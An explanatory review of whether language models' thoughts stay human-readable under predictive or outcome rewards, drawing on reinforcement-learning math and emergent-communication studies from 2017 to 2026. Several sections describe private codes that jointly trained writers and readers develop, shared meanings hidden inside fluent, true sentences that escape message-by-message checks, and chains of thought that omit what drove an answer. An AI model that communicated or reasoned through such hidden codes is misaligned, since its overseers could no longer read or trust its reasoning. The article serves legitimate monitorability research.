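# Do a language model's thoughts stay readable when they are rewarded only for improving prediction?

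## What a predictive reward measures, and why it does not ask for readable language

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In next-token prediction, developers train the network on a large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

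Some continuations are hard to predict in one step. For example, a document might continue "Anna wanted to bake but found no eggs in the kitchen, so she went to the" with the word "shop". A model may predict this better if it first writes down that Anna needs eggs and that people buy eggs. A thought is text that a model writes for its own use before it predicts or answers. Researchers also call it a rationale, or a chain of thought when it is long.

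Ordinary documents rarely contain such thoughts, so supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, requires someone to supply them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these examples. The model generates several thoughts, a formula gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the thoughts with high rewards more likely.

An outcome reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, regardless of what the thought before it says. A predictive reward depends on how much a thought raises the probability of text that is already known. Neither includes a term for grammar, choice of language, or whether a human could follow the thought. A model trained this way might keep writing plain English, or it might undergo language drift, in which its words gradually depart from ordinary usage, in form or in meaning, while it trains for some other goal.

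### The reward and the learning rule

Write T for the thought. The predictive reward is

r(T) = log p(text | context, T) − log p(text | context)

The first term is the log-probability of the real continuation with the thought in the model's context, and the second is its log-probability without the thought. The reward is positive if the thought makes the real continuation more probable, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes it less probable. A thought that raises the probability of "shop" from 0.20 to 0.50 receives a reward of log(0.50/0.20), or 0.916 with natural logarithms.

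A writer produces a thought, and a reader uses it to predict the text that follows. One network can do both, as in *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), which applies a predictive reward to ordinary documents. The paper proves that the reward, averaged over the tokens that could come next, equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error. A predictive reward therefore measures only how much a thought reduces the reader's error.

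The second term of the formula does not contain T, so it sets the zero point and cancels when we compare two thoughts for the same context. The comparison then depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the two thoughts lead to.

The learning rule in most of this work is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, or one of its descendants. Tokens are discrete choices, so a developer cannot simply differentiate the reward through them. REINFORCE samples thoughts, scores them, and shifts the parameters in proportion to

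(r(T) − r̄) · ∇ log π(T | context)

Here π(T | context) is the writer's probability of producing the thought, ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and r̄ is the average reward of several thoughts sampled for the same context. The rule makes thoughts that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) used a version of this rule to teach a model to write short thoughts throughout ordinary web text, but dropped the negative updates because training was steadier without them.

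Three features of the rule affect readability. First, the full rule compares each thought's reward with the average. If one thought raises the probability of "shop" to 0.50 and another to 0.55, their rewards are 0.916 and 1.012 and the average is 0.964, so the rule makes the first thought less likely even though it helped a good deal. Second, the update raises the probability of every token in a thought that scores above average, including a stray foreign word or broken syntax that contributed nothing. Third, the rule acts only on thoughts that the writer samples, which slows any move towards text that the writer hardly ever produces.

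### How close an outcome reward comes

Suppose the reward is 1 when the model's sampled answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. For a given thought, the average reward over many sampled answers is

1 · p(reference answer | question, T) + 0 · (1 − p(reference answer | question, T))

which is just the probability of the reference answer given the thought. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, start from this identity in a comparison of reward formulas. An exact-match outcome reward and a predictive reward push on the same quantity, and the predictive reward takes its logarithm.

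The logarithm matters most when the probability is small. A thought that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds only 0.0009 to the expected outcome reward but 2.3 to the log-probability. The chance of an exact match is practically zero when the reference answer is as long as a written proof. On such material, the models of Kwiatkowski and colleagues learned almost nothing from the plain probability reward, but the log-probability reward still worked as a training signal.

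Neither reward directly favors readable thoughts, because a thought affects each reward only through the probability it leads to. Evidence about models trained on correct answers is therefore relevant to predictive rewards too. It should be applied with some caution, since the logarithm changes which thoughts get the strongest training signal. In the same comparison, log-probability rewards shortened thoughts early in training on mathematics problems, and the other two kinds of reward did not.

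### Swapping the words leaves the reward unchanged

In most of these methods, training changes the reader as well as the writer. The gradient of the log-probability reward that Kwiatkowski and colleagues study has two parts. A REINFORCE part adjusts how the model writes thoughts, and a supervised part raises the probability of the reference answer given the thought. Hatamizadeh and colleagues train only on the thought tokens, but the writer and reader share all their parameters, so the reader changes too.

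Joint training opens the door to an argument from symmetry. It runs as follows.

1. Start with a writer and a reader that do well with English thoughts, and call their average reward R.
2. Pick any relabelling of the vocabulary. A small one will do: exchange "eggs" and "Tuesday" and leave every other token alone.
3. Build a new writer that applies the exchange to whatever the old one would have written. Where the old writer produced "Anna needs eggs", the new one produces "Anna needs Tuesday", with the same probability.
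4. Build a new reader that undoes the exchange inside thoughts and then predicts as the old one did. In the document itself both words keep their usual meanings.
5. Every old thought now has a counterpart with the same probability and the same effect on the prediction. The term without a thought has not changed at all. The average reward is still R.

If σ is the relabelling, then π′(σ(T) | context) = π(T | context) and p′(text | context, σ(T)) = p(text | context, T), so the two averages are equal. The same is true for every shuffle of the vocabulary, so English is one of an enormous number of codes that earn the same average reward.

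The point is older than language models. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023), a conceptual review, traces it to the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed games in which a sender and a receiver both gain if they coordinate. They settle on a convention that each has good reason to follow, even though it can be arbitrary.

The argument shows only that the reward doesn't favor one code over another, which gives training no reason to move away from English. The "Tuesday" code gets exactly the same reward as English, and reaching it by small steps would require passing through a stage where the writer has switched but the reader has not, which would lower the reward. English is therefore unlikely to disappear through a wholesale switch to a cipher. It is more likely to disappear through small changes that each increase the reward slightly, such as dropping an article, giving a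 word a second meaning, or using a token that the reader has learned to treat as a cue.

Still, if the reward has no preference for English, whatever keeps thoughts in English must come from somewhere else. There are four candidates.

The most obvious source of readability is the starting model, which already writes English when training begins. REINFORCE then reweights what that model produces. Zelikman and colleagues' method has no explicit pressure towards interpretable thoughts, but they expected the thoughts to be at least partly understandable because the model had learned from human language.

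A related system gives some evidence of how much the starting point of training matters. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks at the AI company Anthropic. One network, the writer, describes in words an activation, which is a vector of numbers from inside a language model. The other, the reader, rebuilds the vector from those words alone. The reward is the accuracy of the reconstruction rather than of a prediction about the next stretch of text, but here too the two networks train together and text is the only channel between them. The team first fine-tuned both networks on summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude, and the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings lasted throughout reinforcement learning. In early experiments without this fine-tuning,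 some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

Those garbled runs show that unreadable text can earn the reward. They are weaker evidence that readable text gradually becomes unreadable, because the writer had never been given such a vector as input and produced nonsense from the start.

Shared weights also help keep the meanings of words in thoughts stable. When one network writes thoughts, reads them and models ordinary documents, it uses a single representation of "eggs" for all three. To give the word a private meaning, the network would have to learn an exception that applies only inside thoughts. Zelikman and colleagues tried giving the network separate output layers for thinking and for predicting, but training became so unstable that the network learned nothing. To stabilize training, they eventually removed nearly everything between the model's normal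 output and its thoughts, which also keeps thought words close to ordinary words.

A loss on ordinary text works in a similar way. Quiet-STaR includes one, which penalizes the network whenever it gets worse at predicting documents and so helps words keep their usual senses in documents. RLP has no such loss. Even with one, the protection is indirect, because a network can predict documents well and still use a word differently in its thoughts.

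Finally, training may stop too soon for the language to change much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it likely that enough optimization would eventually lead their writer and reader to use a hidden code, although this happened in none of their prepared runs. Readable thoughts at the end of a short run are therefore weak evidence that thoughts would stay readable in a run a hundred times as long.

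None of the four is a guarantee, and private meanings do arise in small systems. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, built a synthetic sandbox for the same kind of writer and reader, with sentences made by filling slots in a fixed template, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed what Dingeto calls co-adapted private codes, in which the writer put a false word in a slot and the reader's reconstruction depended on it. One code used a slot about which the activation held no information. Dingeto then swapped in an independent reader that had never seen this writer's output. The rate at which the reconstruction depended on the coded slots fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while the reconstruction still depended on true statements.

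This is a small-scale version of the "Tuesday" exchange, and the sentences stayed grammatical throughout. The results look less extreme in larger systems. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the researcher Anurin found one model's reader can still use explanations from another model's writer, though the swap loses the equivalent of roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Evidently, other readers can use much of what such a writer learns. Some of the rest may be private code, and some may just reflect differences between the readers.

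### A reader that does not change

Freezing the reader breaks the symmetry. If the reader is a copy of the model from before training and is never updated, a writer that swaps "eggs" and "Tuesday" loses reward, because the reader still treats "Tuesday" as a day of the week. The writer can no longer use codes that the reader would have to adapt to, and word meanings stay tied to the text the reader learned from.

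A predictive reward does not directly measure grammar or choice of language. A model trained on web text has processed notes, tables and search queries, often in several languages, and can predict from all of them. If "no eggs, buy" helps the frozen model that reads it predict better than a full sentence does, the fragment earns a higher reward.

Long optimization against a fixed scorer also tends to turn up inputs that score well for bad reasons. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points to this weakness in reward models, the networks that score text when developers train on human preferences. Similarly, a string of odd tokens might raise the probability of "shop" through a quirk of one network's weights. Testing the string on a second, independent reader would probably reveal the problem.

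Freezing the reader also has the drawback that it cannot learn to use thoughts better. Zelikman and colleagues note that thoughts at first make a pretrained model's predictions worse, because it was not trained on text with thoughts inserted.

### The KL penalty

Developers can also leave the reader free and charge the writer for moving away from where it began. They keep a fixed copy of the model, usually from before training, as a reference model. Write π(T) for the trained writer's probability of a thought and π_ref(T) for the reference model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

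KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(T) · log(π(T) / π_ref(T))

with the sum over all possible thoughts. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as the writer puts more probability on thoughts that the reference model finds unlikely. The KL penalty is this divergence times a coefficient β, and training then maximizes

Σ π(T) · r(T) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They list cases from translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks in which training on reward alone made a model's text less fluent or less varied.

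With the penalty, the best writer has a simple form. Hold the rewards fixed and treat each π(T) as a free number, with the one condition that they add up to 1. Introduce a multiplier λ for that condition, differentiate with respect to π(T) and set the result to zero:

r(T) − β · (log(π(T) / π_ref(T)) + 1) + λ = 0

Only the first term and the logarithm depend on T. Solving for the logarithm gives

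log π(T) = log π_ref(T) + r(T)/β + constant

and taking exponentials gives the optimum:

π*(T) ∝ π_ref(T) · exp(r(T)/β)

An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same steps. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

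For two competing thoughts the unknown constant drops out:

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to show how a faulty reward can rank a worse sample above a better one. The same argument applies equally well to a language model's thoughts.

Return to Anna, with invented numbers. Without a thought the model gives "shop" a probability of 0.20. A readable thought ("She has no eggs, so she will go and buy some") raises it to 0.50, for a reward of 0.916. A fragment ("eggs∅ buy→") raises it to 0.55, for a reward of 1.012. The reference model finds the fragment 10,000 times less likely than the readable thought. The difference in reward is log(0.55/0.50), or 0.0953, and the fragment overtakes the readable thought only when

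0.0953 / β > log(10,000) = 9.21

that is, when β is below about 0.0103.

| β | Factor in the fragment's favour from the reward | Result at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | readable thought about 3,900 times likelier |
| 0.02 | 117 | readable thought about 85 times likelier |
| 0.01 | 13,800 | fragment 1.4 times likelier |
| 0.001 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | fragment about 2.5 × 10³⁷ times likelier |

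The change is abrupt because the factor in the middle column, which comes from the fragment's 10% edge in prediction, is 1.1 raised to the power 1/β. The readable thought is still favored at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 the fragment's edge far outweighs a ten-thousandfold preference for English. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that with a small enough β, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the original model.

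The coefficients used in practice tend to be low. Kwiatkowski and colleagues set β to 0.001 for mathematics problems and left the penalty out of their main runs on long answers. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried 0.0001 and 0.001 but chose zero, which gave slightly better benchmark scores. These values shouldn't be compared directly with the threshold of 0.0103, because the threshold depends on the length of the thought. If a 50-token thought is 10,000 times less likely than its readable alternative, the difference is a factor of only 1.2 per token. At the same rate, a 500-token thought would be about 10⁴⁰ times less likely, and with the same edge in reward the threshold would drop to about 0.001.

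Training may also never reach the optimum. A writer that samples sixteen thoughts per context will almost never produce something 10,000 times rarer than its usual phrasing, so it has to reach the fragment through partly clipped sentences, each rewarded slightly more than the last. The reader may change during training too. If it learns to use the fragment well enough to raise the probability of "shop" to 0.70, while the readable thought still gives 0.50, the threshold rises from 0.0103 to about 0.037, and penalties between those two values are no longer strong enough.

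The KL penalty does favor some codes over others, because the reference model assigns "Anna needs Tuesday" a lower probability than "Anna needs eggs". Its deeper limit is that it measures improbability under one particular network, which only roughly tracks unreadability. Swapping two first names that are about equally common barely changes the penalty, even though it changes what the thought means. A clear sentence that expresses an unusual idea, on the other hand, can incur a large penalty.

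### Forms of departure

Drift can take several shapes, and more than one may turn up in the same thought.

- Clipped shorthand drops articles, verbs and connecting words, as in "no eggs, buy". A human can often fill in the rest.
- Language mixing puts words from more than one language into one thought, as in "no eggs, also kaufen". Each word is ordinary, and a reader trained on both languages may lose nothing.
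- Shifted word meanings leave the surface intact. This is the form that Dingeto's private codes take, and the hardest to notice by reading.
- Repetition restates a phrase over and over. It is one of the standard symptoms of training on reward alone.
- Meaningless tokens convey nothing to a human. They may carry a code that the reader has learned, or they may only give the network more steps of computation. In earlier work that Zelikman and colleagues cite, a single "pause" token with no content brought a small gain on one question-answering test and did harm on another.
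- Thought collapse is the shrinking of thoughts to a few empty or fixed tokens. It can happen when the reader predicts just as well without them, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues saw it in their runs on long answers.

All of these concern legibility, which is how well a human or another model can follow a thought. Faithfulness is whether the thought reflects the computation that produced the prediction, and a perfectly legible thought can be unfaithful. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites experiments in which a hint planted in the prompt changed a model's answer, but the model's fluent chain of thought never mentioned the hint.

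## 2017 to 2020: agents trained to communicate lose their English

An early case of language drift came from agents trained to negotiate. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 English negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls, each knowing only what the items were worth to themselves. They trained a small network to imitate these dialogues, then used REINFORCE to raise the number of points it won against a copy of itself. When both copies learned at once, their messages stopped being English. Lewis's slides for a talk of the same title show lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", with the ending repeated several more times.

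To keep the language from drifting, Lewis and colleagues froze one of the two negotiators and gave the other a supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The trained agent beat the frozen one by 7.1 points to 4.2. Its perplexity on human messages, a measure of how badly a model predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. They note that some of the rise may reflect different bargaining choices instead of worse English.

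Facebook's *deal or no deal training ai bots to negotiate* describes the added training on human text as a way to stop the agents from developing their own language. Some press coverage raised alarm that the bots had invented one. Georgia Tech's *Facebook AI Researcher Slams 'Irresponsible' Reports About Smart Bot Experiment* (2017) reports that Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, objected to such coverage. The repeated "to me" may have been a code for quantities or a result of unstable training. To tell which, researchers need a task where they know what the English should mean.

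### A translation game with English in the middle

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used translation as such a task. One network, the writer, translates a French sentence into English. Another, the reader, receives only that English and translates it into German. Lee and colleagues first trained each network separately on translated TED talks, so the writer began with real English. They then trained the two together on the French and German versions of 30,000 image captions, keeping the English versions for evaluation.

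The writer's reward for an English message m is

r(m) = log p(German sentence | m)

where the probability is the reader's. This is the predictive reward without its constant second term. The writer learns by REINFORCE. The reader learns by supervised training to produce the correct German from whatever the writer sends, so it can adapt to any new habit the writer picks up.

Lee and colleagues scored both the English message and the final German translation with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. German BLEU measures how well the pair does its job. English BLEU compares the message with the human English caption, and a fall means drift. In early runs, the writer kept sending the same token and its messages grew very long, because nothing rewarded it for stopping. The team therefore capped each message at the length of the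 French sentence.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Writer frozen, reader trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with visual grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a language model of Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with the Wikipedia model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Both, with a language model of image captions and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

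When the writer is frozen, the German score still rises by 6.1 points because the reader gets used to captions. Letting the writer change as well adds another 2.1 points but cuts the English score by more than half. That loss was unnecessary, since every constrained run reached a higher German score than the free run. The free writer settled on a mediocre code, while the constraints kept the other writers away from bad codes in a very large space of possible messages.

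Given a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking on the table, the unconstrained writer sent "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", followed by more repetitions of "table". The reader still produced the German word for "man", so "teaching" had apparently come to mean "man" between them. In one run, the writer used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human English had "child", although no training text linked the two words. These are real cases similar to the exchange of "eggs" and "Tuesday" in the symmetry argument, occurring one word at a time in a pair that began with ordinary English.

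### Why a fluency reward brings back the wrong words

The free writer had lost mainly the small words. Lee and colleagues found that when the human translation contained "to", the writer produced it 22% of the time. For the final period, the rate was 36%. The writer probably dropped common words because they do little to help the reader tell one caption from another.

To restore fluency, the team added a term for how probable the message is under a separate language model q that has read only English:

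r(m) = log p(German sentence | m) + β · log q(m)

With this term, recall of "to" rose to 55% and recall of periods to 84%. Recall of nouns barely changed, from 38% to 39%, and recall of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. The writer also overshot, using common tokens more often than human captions do. It used a smaller vocabulary than the free writer and began adding quotation marks, which are common in language models' training text but rare in captions.

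The formula explains the overshoot. The language model scores the English message without access to the French sentence, so it can't reward the right noun over a wrong one. It can reward only what is common in English generally. A message's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and rare words usually lower it more than frequent ones, so the easiest way to raise it is to replace informative words with frequent ones. Lee and colleagues illustrate how weakly this reward constrains meaning by imagining two agents that agree to use a flawless sentence about democracy to mean "2 elephants and 1 lion".

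The new term also lacks a brake that the KL penalty has. The penalty charges the writer for log π(m) − log q(m), so it stops encouraging a common word once the writer uses it as often as the reference does. The fluency term contains only log q(m) and keeps paying. Lee and colleagues did give the writer a separate bonus for entropy, the variety of its output. If that bonus has weight α and we treat a whole message as one choice, the same derivation as for the KL penalty gives the optimum

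π*(m) ∝ q(m)^(β/α) · p(German sentence | m)^(1/α)

When β equals α, this is the KL case. When β is larger, the exponent on q exceeds 1, which increases the ratios between the language model's probabilities. At an exponent of 2, a phrase that is 500 times more likely than another in ordinary English becomes 250,000 times more likely in the writer's messages, before accounting for the reader's effect.

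Lee and colleagues used visual grounding to add the missing tie to meaning. Every caption in the data belongs to a photograph, so they added a reward from a fixed model that matches captions to pictures. A message about democracy would not match a photograph of elephants. Without the language model, this reward barely improved the English score, since a jumble of the right words can still match a picture. Using both worked best, and the team found no swaps like "punk" in those runs. Even so, the best English score, 26.24, was slightly below the writer's score before the game began.

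### Three kinds of drift

Visual grounding works because there is a picture showing what the message should mean. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) studied how drift looks to a human partner, and found a kind that can occur even when messages are fluent and match the picture.

In the game used by Lazaridou and colleagues, the writer sees two cartoon scenes, one of which is the target, and sends a message. The reader sees the same scenes and has to choose the target. Both gain a point if the reader is right and lose one if not. The researchers distinguish three kinds of drift and give a measure for each.

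- Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. Its measure is the log-probability of the message under a language model that sees only text.
- Semantic drift is a loss of literal truth about the target. Its measure is the log-probability of the message under a model that also sees the target image, together with the overlap between the message and human captions.
- Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the trained partner takes a message to mean and what a human takes it to mean. As a stand-in for it, the team compared how often each of them chose the correct scene.

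The team tried several ways of turning an image captioning model into a player. For each, the table gives one caption for the same pair of scenes, the average fluency score (closer to zero is more fluent), and how often human listeners chose correctly on the difficult scenes (guessing gives 50%).

| Writer | Sample caption | Fluency | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | "mike is wearing a hat" | −8.6 | 78% |
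| Trained on reward, no KL penalty | "it is camping camping […] camping" | −442.0 | 62% |
| Trained on reward, with KL penalty | "mike is sitting on the tent" | −11.8 | 69% |
| Reranker, product of experts | "the tent is in the tree" | −10.2 | 81% |
| Reranker, noisy channel | "jenny is wearing a funny hat" | −10.0 | 86% |

The KL penalty repaired nearly all of the structural damage and left the sentences readable, but they could still be false. One caption wrongly described Mike as on the tent. Human listeners also did worse with the fine-tuned model's captions than with those of the original captioning model, which had never received a reward. Both models saw only the target image. The rerankers saw both scenes, so comparing them with the fine-tuned model is a little unfair to fine-tuning.

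A reranker keeps the captioning model frozen. The model proposes 20 captions for the target, a small scoring network picks one, and only the scoring network learns from the reward. Structural drift is almost impossible, because "camping camping camping" is never among the candidates. Semantic drift is rarer but can still occur, because the captioning model makes mistakes and the scoring network can learn to pick the ones that earn reward. One version of the reranker scores each candidate by combining the captioning model's probability with a learned estimate of the caption's usefulness. When the weight on the captioning model's probability was set to zero, this version came to use "tree" for the ground. The noisy-channel version, which estimates how likely a listener is to pick the target after hearing the caption, did better with people.

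Reranking does not prevent pragmatic drift, because the writer can still signal through its choice among acceptable sentences. Lazaridou and colleagues showed this by replacing the proposed captions with ones that people had written for the target, so that every message was fluent and true. When only the scorer learned on the writer's side, the trained reader chose correctly 88% of the time and humans 92%. When the image-processing networks of both players also learned, the trained reader improved to 96% and humans fell to 88%. In one round the writer sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a human could only guess. The trained reader chose correctly, so the pair must have attached some further meaning to the sentence.

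Telling two scenes apart takes one bit of information. A speaker that can choose freely among five true captions can convey up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, through the choice alone, and with 20 candidates the limit is about 4.3 bits. A speaker and listener trained together can therefore develop a shared code made entirely of good English, and checking individual messages for grammar and accuracy would not reveal it.

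Freezing the reader helped some writers, as we would expect from the symmetry argument. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a reader on informative human captions, froze it, and used it to reward new writers. Human success at the game rose from 69% to 75% for the writer with the KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for the product-of-experts reranker. It hardly changed for the noisy-channel reranker and fell from 71% to 68% for a writer trained on captioning and the game at the same time.

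### Seeded iterated learning

The remedies described so far depend on photographs, a separate language model or a frozen partner. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) looked for a method that needs none of these. They drew on work in cognitive science by Simon Kirby and others, who had studied how a language changes as each generation learns it from a limited number of the previous generation's utterances. Regular patterns survive because learners can pick them up from a few examples, while arbitrary exceptions tend to disappear.

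Seeded iterated learning applies the same filter to a pretrained writer and reader, together called the student. In the translation game, it works as follows.

1. Copy the student. The copy is the teacher.
2. Train the teacher's writer and reader together on the task alone, for 4,000 steps. Its English begins to drift.
3. Have the teacher's writer translate French sentences from the training set, taking its most probable word at each position.
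4. Train the student's writer to imitate those translations, for only 200 steps.
5. Freeze the student's writer and train the student's reader for 300 steps to understand it.
6. Return to step 1 with the improved student.

The student never receives the task reward on its own writing. It trains briefly on the teacher's text, so it picks up the teacher's common, consistent habits before it can memorize the odd ones. Lu and colleagues checked this with a separate language model, which in most rounds assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's. In a toy game with an artificial language, they also trained the student to match the teacher's full probabilities instead of its most likely words. With this method, longer training damaged the student's language, presumably because the full probabilities include the odd habits as well as the common ones.

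Their version of the translation game replaces REINFORCE with an estimator that passes approximate gradients from the reader back through the discrete words. The last column below shows how often an image-matching model picks the right photograph out of 20 using only the English message.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
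| Writer frozen, reader trained | 29.4 | 22.0 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Task only, message length capped | 23.4 | 26.9 | 18.9% |
| Task plus pretraining data, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Task plus pretraining data, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German and kept the English score at its starting level. Its English became more probable under a language model, but its score on the photograph test did not change, so the method improved fluency more than meaning. It also handled rare words poorly. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the student wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Human raters who could see the French preferred seeded iterated learning to the task-only writer in 88% of comparisons, but the study was too small to show whether they also preferred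 it to the pretrained writer.

Lee and colleagues' writer lost 14.8 points of English BLEU under a length cap, while Lu and colleagues' writer lost only 6.0 in nearly the same game. The learning rule is a likely cause, though the two teams' settings differ in other ways too. REINFORCE gradient estimates are noisy, and each noisy update can change the language in ways unrelated to the reward. If the learning rule is the cause, a good part of the 2019 drift came from the optimizer and would shrink with larger batches or better estimates.

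Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which did worse than no constraint on both the English and German scores. They blamed the half of the penalty that rewards variety, because it encourages a drifting writer to explore further. Removing that half helped, though the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning. Their reference model was trained on English captions and was not given the French sentence. Lazaridou and colleagues' penalty instead compared the writer's word probabilities before and after fine-tuning, and it corrected the grammar. The choice of reference model seems to matter as much as the penalty itself.

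None of this trains the writer to resist drift. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with task training alone, the English score began to fall immediately while the German score kept rising.

### A late collapse, and the supervised variant

The rows with pretraining data in the last table show a simpler remedy, supervised self-play, in which the writer learns at every step from both the task and the original human translations, much as Lewis and colleagues' negotiator did. With a weight of 1 on the human text, it looks almost as good as seeded iterated learning. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports longer runs by the same group. The English score collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps, and this was repeatable. A greater weight on human text only delayed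 the collapse and lowered the German score.

To find the cause, the team tracked the angle between the task's gradient and the human text's gradient, the directions in which each pushes the parameters. Early on, the two were roughly perpendicular, so the writer could improve at both. At the point of collapse, they began to point in opposite directions. The human text came from talks and the task from captions, which may explain the conflict, but the evidence is a correlation and the team says the exact mechanism is unclear.

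Seeded iterated learning instead made its writer worse at predicting human translations, as expected for a student that never sees human text after pretraining. In the supervised variant, the teacher trains on the task and on human translations together, while the student still only imitates the teacher. Any conflict between the two gradients then affects the teacher, which is replaced in the next round. This variant avoided the late collapse and had the highest final English score of the methods compared. It predicted human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning but worse than supervised self-play. The alternative of mixing human translations into the text that the student imitates was unstable and needed careful tuning.

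A loss on human text kept the agents' language from drifting for 150,000 steps and then failed, with no obvious sign in the task score. A short experiment on rewarded thoughts could miss a similar collapse.

### A sentence as a hidden code

The players in these games send messages to a partner. An older line of work treats a sentence as something inside a model, and it comes closer to a thought. Miao and Blunsom (2016), in *Language as a Latent Variable*, trained a network to shorten a news sentence s to a summary c, and another to rebuild s from c. The summary is a hidden code whose only required use is to make the original sentence predictable. The training objective is

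Σ q(c | s) · log p(s | c) − λ · KL(q(c | s) ‖ p(c))

where q is the writer, p(s | c) belongs to the reader, and p(c) is a language model trained beforehand on news sentences. This has the same form as a predictive reward with a KL penalty, with λ in place of β, and Miao and Blunsom trained the writer with REINFORCE.

They did not trust the language model alone to keep the code readable, writing that the hidden sentence "could encode almost anything", so they added two further restraints. The writer in this part of the system can only copy words from the source sentence, which reduces its choice at each step from tens of thousands of words to a few dozen. It also shares its copying mechanism with a network trained on between 500,000 and 3.8 million pairs of news sentences and headlines.

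The summaries are readable. For example, a long sentence about a military campaign and school closures became "sri lanka closes government schools". When the writer could only copy words from the sentence, it produced "sri lankan government closure schools escalated", which has good keywords but is a poor sentence. The clipped style is not evidence of drift, since the examples were headlines.

Mathematically, the weight λ should be 1, but Miao and Blunsom set it to 0.1. Every extra word lowers a sentence's probability under the language model, so at full strength the penalty pushes the summaries to be very short. The reader then learns to rely on the words it has already rebuilt and to ignore the summary. A penalty meant to protect language can therefore help strip it of information, which is one possible route to thought collapse.

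*SEQ^3* (Baziotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues, 2019) later dropped the paired headlines. It used a length limit and a pretrained language model to keep the hidden summaries readable, and reported promising results on standard tests. Komatsuzaki (2018), in *Extractive Summary as Discrete Latent Variables*, studied which hidden texts work best when they don't have to be sentences. The best he found were plain lists of a text's most distinctive words, chosen by a standard frequency formula or by how badly a language model predicted them. Keywords are therefore a very good code for rebuilding a text, because a full sentence uses part of its length on words that the reader could have filled in.

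### From messages to private thoughts

The largest difference between these systems and a model that thinks before it predicts is that here the writer has information the reader lacks. In the translation game the writer has the French sentence, in the picture game it has the target, and in Miao and Blunsom's system it has the sentence that the reader must rebuild. The messages have to convey this information, and a code is one way to fit it in. The networks discussed earlier that describe activations in words also belong to this group.

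There is no such gap between the writer and the reader of a thought, because both have the document so far but not its continuation. A thought helps when it contains something the model has worked out, for instance that a person without eggs will probably buy some. A private code for facts already visible in the context would earn no reward. This weakens the most alarming part of the analogy, because much of the pressure that turned "child" into "punk" came from the need to get a caption through a narrow channel. Other kinds of drift remain possible. Intermediate results can be clipped or written in words whose meanings have shifted as easily as messages can, and an empty thought does much less harm than an empty message, since the reader can still predict from the context.

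The effect of training the listener along with the speaker applies more directly to a language model's thoughts. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) reports that, across this field, joint training tends to pull meanings away from the source language and a fixed listener largely prevents this. *Know your audience* (2022) trained a captioning model with two fixed listeners, rewarding it when one understood and the other did not. The captions showed little drift of any of the three kinds, even though the reward gave the model a reason to be obscure to one listener.

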